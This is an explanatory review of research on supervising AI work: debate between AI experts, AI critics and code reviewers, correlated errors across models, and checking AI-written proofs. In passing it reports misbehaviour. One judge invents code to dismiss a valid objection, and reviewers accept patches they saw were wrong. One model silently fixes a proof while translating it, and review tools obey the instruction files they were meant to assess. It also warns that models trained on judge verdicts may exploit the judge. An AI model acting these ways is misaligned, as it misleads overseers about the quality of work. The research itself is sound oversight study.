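
In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science fiction stories. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Both had read the story, but the judge could see only the short passages they quoted, which made up 3.5% of the story on average. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of the time when they talked to only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

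The analysis of the judges' mistakes is small, covering roughly 24 debates, but it separates failures to find the evidence from failures to use it. (A debate could have more than one problem.)

| What went wrong | Share of wrongly judged debates |
|---|---|
| The honest debater did not present important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% |
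| The judge ended the debate after one round | 25% |

In nearly half of these debates, a person who had the whole story and knew the other side was wrong still did not use the evidence well. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to do better, though dishonest debaters would also improve. With GPT-4 as the debater, debate had no advantage over a single expert (78% against 80%).

A larger study from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), looked at judges who start with false beliefs. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known topics in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. Human judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The researchers recruited judges so that about half held a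 mistaken general view of the topic.

With debate, the share of human judges who were right rose from 41.3% (38 of 92) to 57.6% (53 of 92), an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = .028). Consultancy, in which a single AI expert argued for one statement, did not help (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement with debate is encouraging, but the final 57.6% is not clearly better than flipping a coin.

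In another group, judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions, partly because the two groups ended up with similar accuracy. But the uncertainty in that comparison ranges from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit transfers.

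The results for AI judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this could be chance. The stronger AI judges had less room to improve than the human judges because they already knew most of the answers.

In both studies, one debater always defended the true answer. That debater knew from the start that the opponent was wrong and only had to show why. A reviewer of ordinary work doesn't know in advance whether it contains an error, and has to notice that something is wrong before looking for the evidence.

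### Reducing a disagreement to its crux

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the contest with a joint search for the truth. Two AI experts answer a question independently. If their answers differ, they look for the *crux*, the premise or step they disagree on, and either can switch to the other's answer. If they still disagree, the judge has a narrower point to decide. For the free-shipping change, the crux might be whether an order of exactly 50 euros should ship free, which the judge could settle by reading the request.

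On hard multiple-choice questions, weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. The advantage was smaller over simply reading separate arguments from the two experts, which left the same judges right 57.0% of the time. The better expert in each pair was right about 65% of the time on its own, so a judge who always trusted that expert would have done slightly better than one who used the new method.

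The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge that Jiang and colleagues examined most closely nearly always accepted their agreed answer. Since the final answers were wrong more than a third of the time, roughly a third of the discussions must have ended with both experts agreeing on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an *agreement trap*. In each of these cases, one expert had started with the right answer and given it up. The method also assumes that the experts are generally honest, an assumption that debate was meant to make unnecessary.

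### When the critic has to notice the error

An experiment from May 2026 comes closer to ordinary review. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had an AI model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The same model, acting as a critic, then decided whether to agree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The errors occurred naturally, and the critic did not know in advance whether a solution contained one.

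The aim was to test whether debate could provide a reward signal, the score used to train a model based on how well it did. Rewarding a wrong answer is particularly harmful because it reinforces the flawed reasoning. In three of the five pairs of models, judges who heard from both a critic and the model that wrote the solution did better than judges who heard only from that model. They scored 14 to 16 points higher on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, one of those improvements fell to 7 points.

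In a successful case, the task was to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which certain sizes added up to a given sum. The program rejected sums that were too small but set the limit too low. A judge without a critic reran the examples from the problem statement, and they all worked. When a critic argued that the true minimum was higher, the judge tried a tree with three points. The smallest possible sum for that tree is 5, but the program had accepted a request for 3.

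Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Some judges checked less when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts examined, one small OpenAI model did its own checking in 82% when it heard only from the author, but in 31% when it also heard from a critic. In one case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was zero, but the judge dismissed the objection by inventing a line of code that handled zero.

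The critic's first statement accounted for almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an independent second reviewer helps than it is for the round-by-round narrowing that the theory describes. It also tested only the judges' verdicts, without training a model on them. A model trained on those verdicts might learn to exploit the judge.

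### Errors that both debaters miss

The other experiments could not include an error that both sides had missed at the start. Carro and colleagues assigned the true answer to one debater. Michael and colleagues did the same, and kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so somebody could always find the evidence. Jiang and colleagues discarded every question on which both experts were wrong.

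In Elasky and colleagues' study, the critic often accepted a wrong solution. They report how often as a share of all tasks, and the table shows the rate recalculated as a share of wrong solutions.

| Debater and judge | Solutions that were wrong | Wrong solutions the critic accepted | Accepted solutions that were wrong | Judge's gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 38% | 22% | 12% | 14 points |
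| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 39% | 51% | 26% | 16 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 26% | 27% | 9% | 14 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 32% | 53% | 21% | none clear |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 35% | 37% | 19% | none clear |

Between 22% and 53% of the wrong solutions got past both the model that wrote them and the critic. Stronger models have since appeared, and the tasks were hard, so the percentages don't describe current systems. But they show that both debaters miss the same errors often enough to matter, even when the second system's job is to find them. The question of how much this is due to using the same model in both roles also applies to AI reviewers in general.

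Most of these misses seem to have had a similar cause. In 85% to 100% of the cases examined, the critic accepted the author's way of setting up the problem and checked the solution against that instead of against the task itself. The author's argument therefore determined where the critic looked. An AI model made these classifications and no person has checked them, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

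An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument still says there is a mistake somewhere, and prover-estimator debate can turn that suspicion into low probabilities. In these misses, neither debater suspects a mistake, so the judge hears two capable systems agree. In this experiment, 9% to 26% of the solutions that both sides endorsed were wrong.

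## AI models as reviewers and the errors they share

In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the same model wrote each solution and criticised it, which may be why the critic accepted so many wrong ones. Software teams run a similar risk when one AI system reviews another's code, a practice that Duma and colleagues found to be common.

### The case for replacing human reviewers

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that most changes no longer need a human reviewer. A person reads the changed lines, while an AI agent can read the whole file, the tests, the documentation and the history of every function involved, at any hour. Agents also write code faster than people can check it, so Monperrus expects human reviewers to approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. The paper proposes that a separate agent review every change and that people step in only when the agent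 is uncertain or the change is risky.

Monperrus draws on existing studies and presents no new data. The main evidence is that agents solve most of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems users reported to Python projects. But SWE-bench counts a task as solved when the patch passes the tests, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can recognise a wrong patch that passes them.

A reviewer that reads every line makes no search errors, in the radiologists' sense, but it may still benefit from an error prior, because it can fail to recognise an error, or notice it and let it pass. There is some evidence that a model also does better when directed to the right place. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judge solutions to research-level mathematics problems. They first asked it whether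 a whole solution was valid, then whether one particular suspected error was real and serious. Its score for telling good from bad rose from 0.68 to 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model had the full solution both times, though some of the gain may have come from suspected errors that were easy to dismiss.

An AI reviewer therefore has something like an error prior, which it acquired in training and nobody has written down. Other models may have the same one. Monperrus accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write, and suggests requiring approval from several agents, perhaps built on different models. This helps less the more the agents' errors overlap.

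### Agreeing on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They took only the questions that both models had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
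|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more on their wrong answers when they came from the same company or, on HuggingFace, had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced a link between the models.

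The comparison with random choice somewhat exaggerates the problem. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two people answering independently would choose the same wrong option more often than chance. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. As models improve, such questions would make up a larger share of their apparent errors, which might partly explain why more accurate models seem to share more errors.

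Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models, using the judge's own answers as the key. If both models miss the same 15 questions and choose the same wrong option on nine of them, the judge marks those nine answers as right. In the experiment, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge with the wrong answer marks the right one as a mistake.

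Goel and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions using a measure of similarity that also includes the probability a model gives to each option. According to Kim and colleagues, that work found that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike, and that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves.

A team might hope to avoid shared errors by choosing a reviewer from a different family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models from five families, which judged whether short claims were true. They called it *false agreement* when two models both accepted a false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

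```
false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

The shared-miss formula can be adapted to two different reviewers. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

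The measured correlation fell from 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family to 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that infer a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its text. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). One reason is that two families had only one model each, and these models, which were less accurate than average, could appear only in cross-family pairs.

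Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. A team would therefore learn more by testing the pair of models it plans to use than by checking that they come from different companies. The models in this study judged fixed claims, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in those that had it. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model reviews work another wrote.

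Some shared errors are easy to expose. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models each accept both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. The contradiction shows that each model is wrong about one of these claims, even without an answer key. But without a key, two models that consistently get the comparison backwards look the same as two that get it right.

### Patches that pass the tests

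Shen, Zhang and Wang tested AI reviewers on plausible-but-wrong patches in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (November 2026). AI agents had written 90 patches for Django, a Python framework for building websites, and all of them passed SWE-bench's tests. The researchers ran stronger tests, later checked every label, and classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models then reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the whole project and write and run their own tests.

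The table shows the share of wrong patches that each model accepted.

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

False alarms were much rarer, affecting two to seven of the 35 correct patches. A reviewer like this still helps. If 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, as the stronger tests suggest for Django, keeping only those that Opus accepts at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%.

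Closer review by an AI model still costs more. An Opus review cost about 4 cents at the low effort setting and 12 cents at the high one. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without any of the reasoning that these models normally produce before answering, and six of those patches were wrong.

Different reviewers tended to miss the same patches. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort failed to stop 28. If their misses had been independent, about 13 patches would have got past both, but 21 did. Adding Haiku's review to Opus's would therefore have stopped only five more patches. Shen and colleagues found that the patch under review accounted for 56% of the variation in what the reviewers caught, and the model and effort level for 5%.

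In many of the misses, the reviewer had noticed the problem. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect that made it wrong, and in another 64 the reviewer described it in part. A human reviewer who did this would be making a decision error, unless the defect didn't matter.

The main uncertainty in the study is whether accepting a wrong patch was always a mistake. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, in which case accepting the patch was reasonable. The report clearly required that behaviour for only six patches, and Opus at high effort accepted one of them. Opus 5.5 made these judgements after the experiment, and no person has repeated them yet. Without the 32 doubtful patches, Opus at high effort accepted eight of the remaining 23 (35%) and Haiku accepted 11 (48%).

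Knowledge from training may also have misled the reviewer. Given only the problem reports, Opus could reproduce about two thirds of the official fixes' lines that did not appear in the reports. At high effort, it accepted 57% of wrong patches when it could reproduce the whole fix and 31% when it could reproduce only part. It may have accepted patches that resembled the fix it remembered without checking them closely against the report and the code. But the problems whose fixes it knew best may also have been harder to review, which could explain the difference.

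Comparing work with a known answer can cause false alarms too. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge with access to human proofs flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs, and two experts confirmed 26 of them. In the other three, the judge flagged a missing case that the human proof covered but the statement did not require.

Shen and colleagues tested models from only one company, so other AI reviewers might do better or worse. A reviewer can accept few wrong patches simply by rejecting more patches overall, so a team choosing between models would also need to compare how often each one rejects correct patches.

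### Instruction files

Tests give code reviewers some evidence, but nothing similar exists for agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Developers use these files to tell coding agents which commands to run, which conventions to follow and which folders to leave alone. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files. In about 72% of them, nobody substantively reviewed the change to the instruction file.

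Yang and colleagues then collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised in 446 of the pull requests, and had three AI tools review the same changes with access to the whole project. OpenCode, running DeepSeek-v4-pro, raised 75 of these concerns (3.9%). Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, raised 62 (3.2%), and Codex, running GPT-5.5, raised 25 (1.3%). All three models are older than the ones Shen and colleagues tested.

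These percentages measure how many of the human reviewers' concerns each tool recovered, not how many errors it detected. A tool recovered a concern only if a passage in its review made the same point in the same direction, so valid points that the human reviewers had missed did not count. Many of the concerns were judgements about whether a rule was worth having, not errors. Most importantly, Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the concerns a second person would have raised. If two people would often comment on different things, a low figure is weaker evidence against the tools. The results show that these tools would not have replaced the human comments, but not that they missed 96% of what was wrong.

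The concerns that the tools missed seem to have mattered. Where the outcome was recorded, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed and 55% of those that at least one tool recovered. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because Yang and colleagues treated an author's response as one sign that a concern was valid.

In the original pull requests, human and AI reviewers had also looked for different things. The table shows the share of each group's comments that concerned each of four kinds of problem.

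| Kind of problem | Human comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The file contradicts itself or the project | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

An AI reviewer that could see the whole file had in effect replaced the human prior about where errors are likely to be with a different one. It favoured problems visible on the page over omissions, which are hard for any reviewer to see.

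None of the three tools identified any of the 38 concerns about invented content. In one case, a person pointed out that an instruction file referred to a nonexistent `services/` folder, but OpenCode's review praised the file for using the correct folder structure instead of the old `services/` one. Some of the tools also loaded the file under review as their own instructions and followed the rules they were supposed to assess.

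Using all three tools would have recovered 132 concerns, or 6.9%. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the tools found largely different concerns, and only three concerns were found by all of them. But the tools overlapped more than chance would predict, because they would together have recovered about 158 concerns if their successes had been independent.

AI tools do better at reproducing human comments on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark on which individual tools recovered 20% to 32% of those comments, and another on which the best tool scored 73% to 77%. The gap between the two suggests that the result depends heavily on the material and on what counts as a match.

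### Twelve checks of one proof

Mathematics is a useful second test because experts can usually agree on whether a step in a proof is wrong. In October, *On the Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) proved a conjecture about a number attached to each elliptic curve, with AI models supplying most of the argument. Chi ran 12 separate checks of a draft with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the models reported no mistakes in any of them.

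Liu then checked the draft with Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, running on the older model GPT-5.6 Sol. OSVerify found a false claim that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers, which are number systems that extend the fractions. It also suggested a repair for the three places where the claim mattered, and the theorem still held.

If each of the 12 checks had an independent 50% chance of catching this error, all of them would miss it only once in 4,096 attempts. Repeated checks with similar models give much less assurance when those models rarely notice the error. If each check had only a 5% chance of catching it, all 12 would miss it more than half the time.

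OSVerify works differently from asking for another opinion:

1. It divides the proof into two parts, then divides each part again, until the pieces are small or it reaches a set limit.
2. For the whole proof and for each piece, a model looks for errors there, with the full text still available.
3. A model then examines each suspected error separately and classes it as not real, minor or substantial.
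4. If the model is confident enough that any one of them is substantial, OSVerify rejects the proof.

Having the model search each piece in turn is like the plan in which a reviewer spends equal time on each part of a change. The result then depends less on where the model would have looked unprompted. Step 3 is a separate check because a model told to find an error in every paragraph will also report some that don't exist.

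Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with majority-style voting, in which one model judges each solution 16 times. They set both methods to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. With gpt-oss-120B, voting rejected 38% of invalid solutions to competition problems and OSVerify rejected 70%. On research-level problems, voting rejected 36% and OSVerify 58%. Extra votes soon stopped helping because they only gave a more precise estimate of how often the same model would object.

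This experiment is better evidence for the method than the case of the Manin constant, which is a single success and involves one of OSVerify's own developers. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Liu describes other cases. In one, OSVerify found an error in an AI-assisted proof that another AI reviewer had missed. After that error was fixed, three more AI reviews found nothing, but OSVerify found a second error that broke the proof. It also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints in one set. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the preprints' main conclusions survived.

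Mistakes in a draft don't necessarily mean that the theorem is false. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August, and found no confirmed substantive error in a principal result that still stood. One supposed error arose because software dropped the bar over a symbol when extracting text from a PDF. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026), an AI-assisted proof, treats agreement among AI agents only as evidence for further checking. That seems sensible, at least until someone has measured how often the agents are wrong together.

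### Formal proofs

Mathematicians can avoid searching a proof for errors by writing it in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks in the same way that every step follows from the rules, so it needs no prior about where errors are likely to be. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. As Liu recounts, he released it in Lean with a short explanatory note. The proof reportedly runs to about 17 million lines, more than any human referee could check by reading.

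People still have to check what the kernel assumes. They have to confirm that the formal statement and the definitions it uses mean what mathematicians think they mean, and that the proof adds no unwelcome axioms, which are assumptions Lean accepts without proof. All this is usually far shorter than the proof, so reviewers may be able to read every line carefully. But the kernel can't detect errors there, because they are mismatches with what people intended.

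*Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) shows one way to limit what one has to trust. The result builds on a manuscript by an internal OpenAI model, but the paper's author relied on a formal proof instead of the manuscript's text. The author also restricted the axioms the proof could use and checked it with a second, independent kernel.

The distinction between the text and the formal proof matters because an AI model may correct an argument while translating it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof:

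```
written proof:       (x − 1)(x + 1)²      wrong: gives −1 at x = 0
correct factoring:   (x + 1)(x − 1)²      gives 1 at x = 0
```

They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof with the correct factoring, which Lean accepted. A reader who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might conclude that the written argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for a much larger proof. In September, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. In one estimate, the paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it requires m + 5. A second estimate has a different bound and proof in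 the Lean code than in the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's version is wrong. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger estimate elsewhere can't rely on the Lean proof for it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They show that this task is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop). Their result concerns the worst case, so a reviewer can't use it to estimate how often a translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong.

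Software adds a further difficulty because someone first has to write the requirements as a formal statement. In the free-shipping example, if the requirement were written as "orders of more than 50 euros ship free", a proof checker would accept the faulty `>` as correct. If the statement covered only shipping fees, the checker would not flag a payment timeout of 3 seconds.

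## Tests with known errors and estimates of those that remain

Few kinds of work have anything like a proof checker, so a team that reviews AI-written changes doesn't know how many errors it misses. To measure this, the team can plant errors in some changes and count how many its reviewers find. Reviewers who find 15 of 20 planted errors have a detection rate of 75% for those errors. Their rate for errors that nobody planted is much harder to estimate.

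### The planter's error prior

Whoever plants the errors decides where to put them and what they should look like based on the errors they expect. If they and the reviewers learned about errors from the same kind of work, they will think of much the same ones, and the test will mostly contain errors that the reviewers already look for.

Suppose a team plants 100 errors. It puts 90 where its reviewers expect errors, such as in conditions and limits, and 10 elsewhere, such as in settings files. The reviewers find 81 of the 90 and 1 of the 10, so the test gives a detection rate of 82%. If real errors fall half in the expected places and half elsewhere, the same reviewers would find only 50% of them:

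```
test:          0.9 × 81/90  +  0.1 × 1/10  =  82%
real errors:   0.5 × 81/90  +  0.5 × 1/10  =  50%
```

The team should therefore report a separate rate for each group, so that it can recalculate the overall rate as it learns more about where real errors are. But ten errors are too few to measure the second group's rate well. Finding 1 of 10 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to 45%, which would put the overall rate for real errors between 45% and 67%. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of error that the team didn't plant.

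In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI research. To measure its detection rate, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had helped to write, and the checker found 60% of them. The planted mistakes covered the study's four categories: formulas, text, tables and figures, and cross-references. The checker found 67% of the formula mistakes and 54% of the cross-reference mistakes. The mix of categories matters little here, because reweighting the four rates to match the mistakes the checker flagged in real papers only raises the overall rate to about 62%. A larger uncertainty is whether real mistakes in each category are as easy to find as the planted ones.

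The estimated number of mistakes in the papers depends heavily on what share of them the checker finds. It flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers, and people confirmed 83% of a sample of these. The average paper has about 6.5 real mistakes if the checker finds 60% of them, and about 13 if it finds only 30%.

People who build benchmarks for AI code reviewers make similar choices about what to include. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 16 of 60 older datasets had a separate task for understanding a change, including what else it affects, but only 1 of the 31 from the era of language models did. Newer benchmarks often test this as part of a broader task, so an AI reviewer may score well overall even if it is bad at noticing that a change breaks something in another file.

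### Seeded and natural errors

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces error seeding in software to Mills, who proposed planting defects in a program before testing and using the share that testers found to estimate the number of real defects. If testers find 15 of 20 planted defects and 30 real ones, the estimated number of real defects is 30/0.75, or 40, so about 10 remain. The calculation works only if both kinds are equally easy to find, and Musa and colleagues objected that planted defects are much easier to find. If the testers found only half of the real defects, there were 60, and 30 remain.

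Planted errors can also be harder to find than the natural ones in a test. OpenAI's CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 trained to point out errors in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it on two sets of bugs in ChatGPT's answers. For one set, contractors inserted subtle bugs and were asked to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The other set contained natural bugs that a contractor had pointed out while rating answers. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find, which is not surprising, since somebody had already caught each of the natural ones.

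CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each answer. Contractors who compared reviews without knowing who had written them preferred the AI reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time for natural bugs.

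The difference has at least two possible explanations. The natural set contained only bugs that a person had found, which favours human reviewers. CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, which gives it an advantage on the set of inserted bugs. Neither set represents the ChatGPT errors that nobody noticed.

McAleese and colleagues looked for some of these errors by running a version of CriticGPT on answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, and a critique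 can also persuade people of a bug that doesn't exist. But the result suggests that a second, similar reviewer would miss many of the errors the first one missed.

Anyone who tests with natural errors first has to identify them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long answers in which experts marked the errors. Some errors were inserted, including subtle ones in science explanations that experts rewrote to fool non-experts. Others were natural, such as those in arguments about surgery by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two medical reviewers both faulted 598 sentences in the surgical arguments. Another 479 were faulted by only one reviewer, and the scores leave these out. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it may also remove many of the errors that are hardest to recognise.

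The datasets also show why a test should require reviewers to name the error. In one programming task, human experts correctly judged whether an argument about a piece of code was right 92% of the time, but their description of the flaw matched the answer key in only 60% of the flawed arguments. Part of the gap may come from people describing the same flaw in different ways. Even so, a test that records only "correct" or "flawed" gives credit to a reviewer who rejects bad work for the wrong reason.

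Reviewers may also behave differently when they know that errors are common. Partway through a set of medical questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the AI had got only 20% of them right. One clinician, who answered every question, then agreed with the AI less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians, who had divided the questions among themselves, showed no such change. The later questions may have differed from the earlier ones, but telling reviewers that errors are common could still make a test overstate how well some people review ordinary work.

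*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, November 2026) introduced MathErrataBench, a benchmark that relies mainly on corrections mathematicians made to their own preprints and avoids inserted errors. The team, based at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, argues that inserting errors is effective but can produce "esoteric or unnatural errors" that would not arise in practice. AI models read the original versions of 200 papers, mostly in numerical analysis, and list the problems they find. The table shows how often 11 models, on average, found each kind of problem.

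| Kind of problem | Number | Found by the average model |
|---|---|---|
| Broken proof step | 210 | 53% |
| Missing or violated premise | 173 | 44% |
| Text claims more than the mathematics shows | 131 | 35% |
| Theorem claims more than its proof shows | 93 | 55% |
| Faulty algorithm | 75 | 36% |
| Other false statement | 35 | 32% |

A test using papers seeded only with broken proof steps would give a detection rate of about 53%, while one using papers seeded only with overstated claims in the text would give 35%.

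The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found 77% of all the problems and 45 of the 47 serious ones. But it also reported about 15 problems per paper, compared with two to seven for the other models, and the benchmark doesn't penalize false alarms. The list of natural errors depends on what the authors noticed and corrected, so an error that is hard for everyone to see is less likely to be on it.

Even so, the models often missed the same problems. If their misses had been independent, fewer than one of the 717 problems would have been missed by all 11 models, but 72 were.

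### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by *capture-recapture*. They catch some animals, mark them and let them go, then catch a second group and count how many are marked. Software researchers have applied the same calculation to review. The errors one reviewer finds correspond to the marked animals, and the share of them that a second reviewer also finds estimates the second reviewer's detection rate.

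Suppose two reviewers work separately. Each finds 20 errors, and 16 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 16 of the first reviewer's 20, or 80%. If that rate holds for all errors, the second reviewer's 20 errors are 80% of the total:

```
estimated total  =  20 × 20 / 16  =  25
found            =  20 + 20 − 16  =  24
remaining        =  25 − 24       =   1
```

Suppose that another 25 errors are in files that neither reviewer opens. The two lists are the same as before, so the estimate is still one remaining error, but the true number is 26. The calculation assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find every error. Reviewers with the same prior about where errors are likely to be violate this assumption, and the large overlap between their lists makes the review look almost complete.

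The estimate can also be too high. Two reviewers who deliberately look for different things, such as security flaws and calculation errors, may have few findings in common even if they miss very little between them. False alarms also raise the estimate. If each reviewer in the example also reports five false alarms that the other doesn't, and nobody removes them, the estimated total rises from 25 to 39.

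Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this inflation in a related problem. They searched the text of 1,000 modules from the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis to find where one file used definitions and theorems from another, and compared the results with a complete list taken from the compiled code. About 82% of the simplest search's matches were genuine, and the capture-recapture estimate was 1.22 times the true number of uses. Because the list from the compiled code was complete, the ratio had to be 1 divided by the fraction of matches that were genuine (1/0.818). The search found only 16% of the uses, but this did not affect the ratio. The study counted uses rather than errors, but a team whose AI reviewer raises many false alarms would have the same problem.

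Eick and colleagues brought capture-recapture to software inspections in 1992. They did not know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. Briand and colleagues later tested several versions of the method on inspections in which software professionals at NASA read requirements documents with known defects. These were defects that the documents' writers had introduced by accident or that later work had exposed. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough. If some defects were never found, the estimates were even further below the true number. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute underestimates to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet.

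Briand and colleagues recommended a version called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. With two reviewers, its simplest form takes the total number of errors found and adds half the number that only one reviewer found. For the two lists above, that gives 24 + 8/2, or 28, so an estimated four errors remain instead of one. This estimate is more cautious, but it still leaves out the 25 errors in the unopened files.

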